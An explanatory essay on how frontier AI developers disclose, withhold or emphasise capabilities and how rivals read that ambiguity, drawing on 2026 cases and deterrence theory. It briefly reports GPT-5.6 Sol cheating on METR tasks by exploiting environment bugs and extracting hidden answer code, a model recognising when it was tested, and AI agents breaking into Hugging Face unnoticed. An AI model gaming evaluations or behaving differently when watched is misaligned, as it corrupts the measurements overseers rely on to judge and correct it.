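# Deliberate ambiguity about frontier AI capabilities and how rivals respond to it

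## What is capability ambiguity, and where does it come from?

Capability ambiguity exists when rivals cannot tell what an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's best model can do. A model is a trained AI program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models are the most capable at a given time. Their rivals include competing companies, which want to know how far behind they are, and competing states, which want to know whether another country's laboratories are about to give it a military or economic advantage. The basic concepts apply to both.

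Ambiguity is deliberate when the developer could clear it up and chooses not to. Much of the present uncertainty is not deliberate, because nobody could clear it up. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that deep technical uncertainty was a central theme in interviews with senior American national security figures. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told the interviewers that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

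### Ambiguity, secrecy, bluff and understatement

A developer that practises ambiguity lets outsiders know that a question exists but doesn't answer it. For instance, it might confirm that it has a stronger model in-house but publish no test scores for it. Secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing there is a question at all. Pruet and colleagues recount that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a key, and kept it private for years before it appeared in the open literature. Ambiguity can both deter and alarm a foreign government, whereas a discovery hidden that well can do neither, because the government doesn't know it exists.

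A company can mislead others about its model by bluffing, which means claiming an ability the model lacks, or by understating, which means reporting less than the company believes the model can do. A test or a leak can later expose either one, whereas a developer that leaves open what its model can do has made no claim to disprove.

Some real statements are hard to classify. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company had tied security and monitoring commitments to a threshold of two years of progress in one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public sentence with the private version of the report, which METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was allowed to read. The private version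 put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report gave its best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. This looks less like a plain understatement than Brinsa's framing suggests, since Anthropic also thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low.

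### What a rival can be unsure about

A released model's capabilities are the easiest to find out, because anyone with an account can test it and a competitor can buy as much access as it likes. Outsiders cannot test an internal model, one that its developer has built or uses in-house but has not released. The deployment lag is the time between a developer gaining a capability and outsiders being able to see it. During that time, a rival can only infer whether the developer has the capability.

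How fast the developer is improving is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on internal models. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 measuring this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it saw data on three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times that before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously put its acceleration at 1.7 times, in the technical document for a model named Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher figure to counting the new models that nobody outside could see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi, grants that on public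 models alone one could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

An error about a developer's pace grows over time. If a developer is moving twice as fast as its rival assumes, after six months it will be where the rival expected it to be after twelve, even if the rival judged the starting point correctly. In its overall judgement, METR left room for a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

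A developer can also disclose a system's capability level, meaning what it can do, while withholding the method used to build it. Anthropic did this with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that this evidence could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Disclosing only the level can still help competitors, because one that learns a twofold speed-up is possible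 also learns that the search for it is worth funding.

### Deterrence, attack and information

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it look likely to fail or harmful to whoever attempts it. In deterrence by denial, a state might harden its power grid so thoroughly that a hacker expects to achieve nothing. A state that relies on punishment instead leaves the grid as it is and makes clear that it will answer an attack with a worse one. Pruet and colleagues say AI may change both kinds of deterrence because it shifts the balance between offence and defence. Doubt about a defender's AI can in principle support either kind, since the attacker can't be sure whether the intrusion will work or how the defender will retaliate.

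When deterrence fails, the resulting attack may be preventive or pre-emptive. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a state sabotages a foreign data centre this year because it expects to be helpless against the centre's owner in five years. A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an attack believed to be imminent, such as when a state disables a foreign network tonight because it expects an assault from that network in the morning. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both, as Pruet and colleagues do when they imagine a nation that is permanently behind and considers crippling the leader's AI programme. The distinction is useful because a preventive attacker relies mostly on a forecast of its rival's pace, while a pre-emptive attacker relies on a belief about what the rival has now and means to do with it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction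 (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, is preventive in this sense.

Models of technology races also distinguish between public and private information. Information is public when each side knows both sides' capability, as when two companies' best models have both been through the same trusted test. It is private when each side knows only its own, as when each company has a secret model and its rival can only guess what it can do. The private case makes the easily missed assumption that each developer knows its own capability.

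### The uncertainty that nobody chose

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the model over a hundred software tasks, ranging from a few minutes of human work to a day.

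Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with such runs, and each choice gave a different model:

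| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR called none of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

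Capability can be hard to measure even when a model is honest. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains that the interval is wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. A test locates a model's limit between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, and few tasks were left to establish the upper end. Lee concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

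GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a different case because its scores were precise but disagreed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out for itself. On the day of release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came almost entirely from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and carries its moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own products. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

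ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things, which seems right. The Standard harness compares companies on equal terms, while the adapter comes closer to showing what a customer or an adversary could get out of the model. But a developer can be slow to notice the gap between the two in its own product. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes staff as "puzzled" by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July. They found that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the record grew long. Fixing both faults raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

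Some of the ambiguity comes from choosing which number to publicize. OpenAI opened its launch page for Astra with the 99.9%. The comparison that then spread was with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without mentioning the difference in harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge jump. Which model leads also depends on the measure. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index from the research group Epoch AI, but behind it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

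Better tests have not closed the gap. In November METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Yet METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is that some work can't be graded by a program. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

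Estimates of a model's capabilities can be too low or too high. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, and the institute warned that its results show the model's minimum capabilities, not their upper limit. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour or a low score harder to trust. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks overestimation is the larger mistake, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives him some support, estimating that the company's agents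 completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. A benchmark horizon of a working week is roughly ten times longer, although the tasks differ too much for the ratio to count as a measurement.

Rivals are therefore uncertain about a model's capabilities for two reasons. The developer does not fully know what the model can do, which no disclosure policy can fix, and it does not disclose everything it does know. Only the second is deliberate, but outsiders find the two hard to tell apart. A company can therefore hide what it knows by claiming that capabilities are hard to measure, and one that is honestly unsure may be suspected of hiding something.

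### One silence, several readings

How a rival interprets silence depends on why it thinks developers keep quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival expects a developer with a breakthrough to say nothing 90% of the time and a developer without one to say nothing 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, silence then doubles the odds of a breakthrough. A rival that initially thought a breakthrough was 5% likely moves to about 10% and probably does nothing, while one that started at 50% moves to 67%. If the rival instead believes that successful developers boast, and the two percentages are swapped, the same silence halves the odds.

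Beliefs about motive differ as widely as beliefs about technology. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* notes that strategic ambiguity considered acceptable in one culture can look like deception in another. Pruet and colleagues observe that poor visibility into the competition can raise fears that invite a first strike, or make a state complacent while its position erodes. A government that thinks the developer's home state is strong and able to retaliate has reason to be cautious when it hears nothing. One that sees AI as an ordinary technology that spreads slowly may carry on as before. One that expects someone to gain a decisive strategic advantage soon, meaning a lead large enough for the holder to impose its will on all rivals, may take the silence as a sign that it has little time left to act.

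## What do frontier developers disclose, withhold and exaggerate?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced models that the public could not yet use. They published a good deal about what the models could do but very little about how they had built them. Outsiders could check only a small part of the companies' claims about the models' hacking skills, which are of obvious interest to foreign governments.

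### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Its *System Card* (2026), the kind of technical report developers usually publish when they release a model, attributes the decision "largely" to the model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling widely. The company said its main safety policy had not required it to hold the model back.

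Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners with access to Mythos Preview, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and the terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, so at least one rival could examine Mythos Preview directly. OpenAI is not a named partner. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that OpenAI was preparing a restricted release of a similar model.

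Anthropic published detailed scores. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a general description, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, scored 67%. In another test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had earlier managed this twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did it reliably. However, the test ran without some of the browser's normal defences, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs.

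Outsiders had a few ways to verify the claims. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's maintainers had already fixed that flaw, so Anthropic could publish the details for any expert to confirm. But Anthropic also reported that over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing their details would have helped attackers.

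Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its bug reports for many of the unfixed flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact report in April and didn't invent the finding later. Until then, outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw is or how much help the model had in finding it.

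Anthropic also let outside groups, including government bodies, METR and Epoch AI, test Mythos Preview. Its system card summarises some of the results without naming the testers. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox (a sealed-off computer) with up-to-date patches. The testers concluded that it could attack small company networks with weak security by itself. They treated their results as a minimum because the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

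The claim that outsiders were least able to check was Anthropic's explanation for why its models were improving faster. Anthropic combined many test scores into one index, fitted one straight line to its models' scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, and compared the slopes. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on the date. If AI had caused that acceleration, Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one. The company attributed the acceleration to discoveries by its human researchers. It called these discoveries its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research. It showed external reviewers more of the details.

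Anthropic did not say exactly how much Mythos Preview sped up its overall progress, but a competitor could still estimate it from what Anthropic disclosed. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic wrote that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that reaching two would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain doubles it, that power is about 0.19. The implied speed-up in April was therefore around 30%, since four raised to that power is 1.3. This estimate is rough and depends on the assumed formula, but it is much more informative than "less than two".

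### OpenAI's statements about Astra

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are under its Preparedness Framework. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI can rate a model's hacking ability as High or Critical under the framework, and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests.

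"Cannot rule out" describes OpenAI's evidence and is compatible with very different beliefs about the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses one unit by treating a harmless model as dangerous and twenty by treating a dangerous one as harmless. Caution then has the lower expected loss once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A developer following that rule would issue the same warning at 6% as at 90%, so a rival could not tell from the warning how likely the developer thought danger was.

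OpenAI's wording became firmer over the next few weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI referred in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra did meet the threshold. It said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The uncertainty in early August looks at least partly genuine, since OpenAI reduced it by running more tests and then published a more alarming answer.

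OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model OpenAI had "ever broadly deployed". That phrase would be true whether or not OpenAI had a stronger model in-house.

OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber activity before launch, so the release did not show everyone how well the model can hack. A competitor with an ordinary account sees only what Astra will do with those protections in place, which may be much less than it could do without them. Anthropic made the same division explicit in June, when it released one model in two forms. It offered Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Rivals can test a released model freely on most subjects, but developers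 are most likely to block tests of hacking and biology.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. A mathematician can check a proof without having access to the model or trusting the company. In that respect a proof is better evidence than a benchmark score, which outsiders can't verify until the model is available.

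A collection of proofs sets a minimum for the model's ability. Readers cannot tell from the proofs alone how many problems the model failed to solve, how much the attempts cost or how far people steered them. A model that solves 50 of 60 problems can produce the same manuscripts as one that solves 50 of 5,000.

OpenAI had used mathematics in a similar way the year before. Delaney and Acharya noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that one of OpenAI's models had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would stay unreleased for months. Mathematics lets a developer show off an internal model without giving attackers anything useful. It also leaves rivals unsure of the model's other skills, since ability at proofs is only indirect evidence of ability at hacking or AI research.

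### Open weights in China

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer releases them openly, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Rivals can then test it without usage limits and try to remove its safeguards, so they can learn far more than they could through an account the developer controls.

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in this form. The Wire China reported that within a day the model overtook Claude Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard that ranks models on building the visible parts of websites, the first time a Chinese model had done so. The next day, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development. For foreign companies and governments, the release removed most of the doubt about what Moonshot could offer the public that month.

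A company can publish the weights of one model while keeping back a stronger one, so published weights do not establish what Moonshot had in-house. The weights alone are also not enough to work out the full training method. The Wire China suggested that limits on open releases may now be necessary, but that is a view about future policy and does not show that Moonshot or any other Chinese developer has withheld a model.

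### How far ahead are the internal models?

The clearest dates are for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal safety review, and announced the model 42 days later. By then, some partners had been using it for several weeks. The deployment lag was six weeks for someone who read the system card and longer for someone who needed to test the model, because Anthropic never released it to the general public.

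Anthropic appears to have issued a Risk Report, its regular public assessment of the dangers of its models, on the same day that staff got access to Mythos Preview. The most capable model in that report was Opus 4.6. Anthropic's rules required the report to cover an internal model only if the company judged that the model could pose significant extra risks, so leaving out Mythos Preview did not necessarily break them. But a government that relied on the report to identify Anthropic's best model would have had outdated information from the day it was published.

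The published scores help show how large the capability gap was during those weeks. The difference on CyberGym was 16 percentage points. In an AI research task, outside testers asked each model to rediscover five insights from unpublished work, and Mythos Preview found four while Opus 4.6 found two. The gap was less clear in a task to speed up code. Opus 4.6 sped it up 190-fold with Anthropic's standard supporting software, compared with 399-fold for Mythos Preview, but reached 427-fold with experimental software. A rival with better tools can sometimes get better results from a public model than its published scores.

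Other evidence is less exact. Delaney and Acharya wrote that the models behind the main AI products each spend months in-house before release, although some of that time goes on safety testing. Economists have begun to build this gap into their theories. As evidence of the gap, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot study of risks from companies' internal AI agents in February and March 2026. Their economic model treats the gap as a fixed delay of unspecified length, and a longer delay makes it harder for companies to slow down together.

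Dates like these probably understate the problem, because they cover only models that developers chose to announce. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test, and OpenAI did not know until a week later. Fortune (2026) reported that a model OpenAI has never publicly named played a key part and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Such a model has no release date, so any average of the time between development and release leaves it out.

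When development speeds up, the same lag hides more progress. METR estimates that Anthropic is developing at 1.9 times its old pace. At that rate, six weeks of internal work would have taken more than eleven weeks before the speed-up.

### Why developers keep quiet, and why they boast

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse, and the thousands of unfixed flaws make that believable. Commercial advantage may be just as strong a motive. Delaney and Acharya argue that a company whose model speeds up AI research has little reason to sell it to competitors who would use it to catch up. They point out that Google already gave its engineers an internal coding assistant trained on its own data. Keeping a model in-house also prevents distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers.

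Scarce computing power gives developers another reason to limit access. Serving a large model to customers takes many chips that the developer could instead use to train its next model. Anthropic did not present Project Glasswing as a way to save chips, but its word "largely" allows for reasons besides hacking. A company short of chips would also have had an incentive to limit access.

An announcement can also attract thieves. Delaney and Acharya note that a state that steals public models will always be months behind, so it has to go after the internal ones. They point out that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that an American government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. A foreign intelligence service may therefore know far more about an internal model than the public does, and a developer's silence may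 keep information from its competitors but not from its most dangerous adversaries.

Regulation can lead a developer to understate or overstate a model's danger. Admitting that a model has crossed a danger threshold can bring legal duties as well as extra work under the company's own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after issuing its warning, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. But a company that wants government limits on AI may gain from stressing the danger. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

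The reasons to boast are more familiar. Investors pay more for a share of a company that seems to be ahead, and researchers prefer to work on the best models. Customers may put off signing with a competitor if they hear that something better is coming. A government choosing a partner for defence work will want the strongest system it can get. A model can impress all of these audiences before they can use it.

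Exaggeration is harder to prove than silence, and much of it may be sincere. Anthropic followed up several early claims by its staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution unaided. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had only carried out a method that a person had specified. A company that announced such results before checking them would have overstated them without meaning to.

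Selective emphasis is more common than outright falsehood. OpenAI's launch page for Astra led with the higher of two scores on the same puzzle games. On its launch page for Project Glasswing, Anthropic claimed that AI models can now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. Readers had to go to the system card for Mythos Preview to learn that the model had failed to break out of a well-maintained sandbox, and that the networks it attacked successfully had no active defences. The two documents are consistent, but someone who read only the launch page would think the model much more capable than someone who read both.

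### One statement, several audiences

A public statement reaches everyone, including people the developer would rather tell something different. Anthropic would presumably like customers to think its model is powerful and thieves to think it isn't worth stealing. It would like its own government to see the model as a national asset, but doesn't want a hostile government to see it as a weapon.

Project Glasswing's launch page shows how the same disclosure can read differently to allies and rivals. Anthropic quoted prices for customers, invited other AI companies to help set standards and said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with American officials. It also named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of cyberattacks and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. An American official could find all of this reassuring.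 An official in Beijing would learn that an American company had a powerful hacking tool, was discussing its offensive capabilities with the American government and regarded China as an adversary.

The Astra warning also had a mixed readership. OpenAI said it was sharing the news to be transparent with the public and the safety and security communities. It gave the statement to Axios first, which also brought the news to investors, customers and foreign governments. The phrase "cannot rule out" can sound responsible to a regulator and impressive to a customer, whether or not OpenAI chose it with either reader in mind.

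Developers can partly avoid the problem by telling different people different things in private. Anthropic briefed officials, showed reviewers details it withheld from the public and let selected partners use the model. On 6 October 2026 it expanded its programme for security professionals into three tiers of access. These arrangements give some rivals more information than others. Google could run Mythos Preview on its own software in April, while a foreign ministry had to rely on the public documents and what its spies could find.

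A developer may make a public statement without considering how a rival will read it. A rival that has only that statement may mistake a true warning for marketing, or a boast aimed at investors for a military threat.

### Do developers say they are deterring rivals?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse, and withheld details of its method because its research is sensitive. OpenAI said it issued its Astra warning to be transparent. In these explanations, neither company mentioned trying to deter rivals by keeping them unsure.

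A developer with a policy of deliberate ambiguity might prefer not to announce it, so the lack of a statement does not prove that no developer has one. It is not evidence of such a policy either, because commercial advantage and fear of misuse would lead a company to withhold the same things even if it had never considered deterrence. Anthropic's call for a decisive American lead comes closest to a strategic motive, and the company made it on a page advertising its model's capabilities.

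## Did ambiguity about weapons deter rivals or provoke them in the past?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it keeps rivals unsure to deter them, but governments have for decades kept rival states unsure about their weapons for this purpose. The uncertainty may have protected some of these governments, but in other cases it helped bring on an invasion or an arms build-up.

### How doubt can replace a weapon

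*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses game theory to examine whether the world would be safer if every weak state had to admit weapons inspectors. In the model, a big power known to be well armed must decide whether to attack a small power that may have secretly acquired advanced weapons.

Each player knows something the other doesn't. The big power knows how much it would gain from an attack. It could be a dove, which would rather not attack at all, a hawk, which will attack even an armed opponent, or an opportunist, which will attack if it expects the small power to be unarmed. The small power knows why it wants weapons. It is probably a normal state that wants them for self-defence, but there is a small chance that its leader would do something more dangerous with them, such as share them with terrorists. Baliga and Sjöström call such a leader "crazy",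 although he is rational and only his aims differ.

The big power moves first by sending a tough or conciliatory message, which carries no penalty. The small power then decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. Only the small power learns whether the programme succeeded. It then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

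If the small power refuses inspection, an opportunist has to guess whether it is armed. Suppose the opportunist would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 3 by attacking an armed one. It breaks even when the chance that the state is armed is 25%, and above that it does better not to attack. An unarmed state is then safe from this opportunist, provided that enough states in its position do arm to make the threat believable.

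Refusing inspection also makes the weapon less valuable. In the made-up figures below, 50% of big powers are doves, 40% are opportunists and 10% are hawks. The small power loses 100 if it is attacked while unarmed and 40 if it is attacked while armed. Doubt about whether it is armed is assumed to deter half the opportunists.

| | Chance of attack if unarmed | Chance of attack if armed | Expected loss if unarmed | Expected loss if armed | Value of the weapon |
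|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reveal the truth | 50% | 10% | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Nobody outside knows | 30% | 30% | 30 | 12 | 18 |

A weapon prevents some attacks and makes the rest less severe if inspectors reveal everything, but it only makes attacks less severe if nobody outside can see it. A state that could build the weapon for 30 would therefore do so under inspection but not under ambiguity. The big power can gain by staying ignorant because fewer states arm.

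A state that does have the weapon has less obvious reasons to hide it. If every armed state showed its weapons, rivals would infer that any state that refused was unarmed, and ambiguity would be impossible. Baliga and Sjöström argue that showing the weapon may convince the big power that the state's leader is crazy and worth attacking despite almost any losses. But their model also has a stable outcome in which armed states always reveal their weapons. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what the states expect of each other, and the model doesn't determine those expectations.

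How much the big power benefits from ambiguity depends on the cost of the weapon. If the weapon is so expensive that the small power wouldn't build it even in full view, ambiguity hides information without preventing any arming. If it is so cheap that the small power will probably build it anyway, at least some opportunists would rather have inspections. All kinds of big power prefer not to know only when the cost is between these extremes. The small power can still lose out, because some opportunists will gamble on attacking it when seeing its weapons would have deterred them.

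Demanding inspections can backfire too. In one version of the game, some opportunists send the tough message because they want to know whether an attack is safe. The small power responds by arming, because it expects to have to prove its strength. Doves and hawks both send the conciliatory message to discourage arming, but hawks do so because they would rather attack an unarmed state. The conciliatory message reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

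Baliga and Sjöström also mention a "tough dove", a government that would leave an unarmed state alone but would attack an armed one for fear of where the weapons might end up. Doubt about whether a state is armed gives this kind of government a reason to attack it.

### When it pays to show a secret capability

Some military advantages disappear once the enemy learns of them, whereas a nuclear bomb still works after an inspector has counted it. Green and Long (2017) call these advantages clandestine capabilities in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make the submarines harder to hear. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

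A government that hides such a capability completely gets no deterrence from it. John LaMonica, an American air force major, gives an extreme example in a student paper for Air University (2021). During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American crews used practice depth charges and hand grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain believed he was under attack and meant to prepare the torpedo for launch, but a senior officer on board talked him out of it.

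Rivals may not believe a government that merely claims to have a secret capability, but demonstrating it may teach them how to counter it. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, argues that revealing a capability can still be worthwhile in a long peacetime rivalry. The decision depends on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary is likely to respond, so a government should hide something it can't replace and the enemy can easily counter, but it can show something ordinary to an enemy that is slow to adapt.

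Green and Long give one American example of concealing a capability and one of revealing it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept the programme secret. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. This disclosure risked less because the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

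A government can sometimes avoid the choice by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real but fed them false technical details. As late as 1988, the CIA had found no sign of a Soviet countermeasure. Green and Long say only that this "may have bolstered deterrence", which is fair because no Soviet decision is known to have depended on it. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (2025) summarises Green and Long's account of another disclosure, in which the Carter administration leaked a directive to the New York Times to let Moscow know that American missiles were aimed at its political leadership.

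In *Article Review 145*, a review of the later article, Holmes (2020) adds that secrecy can hurt military performance, because a force that never practises with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly in war. He also points out that appearances can make a force seem stronger or weaker than it is. Soviet warships impressed observers with the missiles and antennae on their decks, while superior American ships kept theirs out of sight and looked weaker.

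### Israel's undeclared bomb

Israel has never publicly acknowledged having nuclear weapons, although some estimates date its first ones to 1967. Baliga and Sjöström quote a journalist who explains this silence as a way to create a deterrent without an open declaration, which could bring sanctions or start a regional arms race. They also cite a North Korean vice foreign minister who gave visiting American scientists a similar reason for his country's ambiguity. He told them that the United States might act against North Korea if they went home and said it already had nuclear weapons.

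In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel despite its nuclear weapons. LaMonica rates the weapons' deterrent value in that war as "none". He notes that Israel's conventional forces had deterred Egypt several times in the preceding years, so Egypt was not simply determined to go to war.

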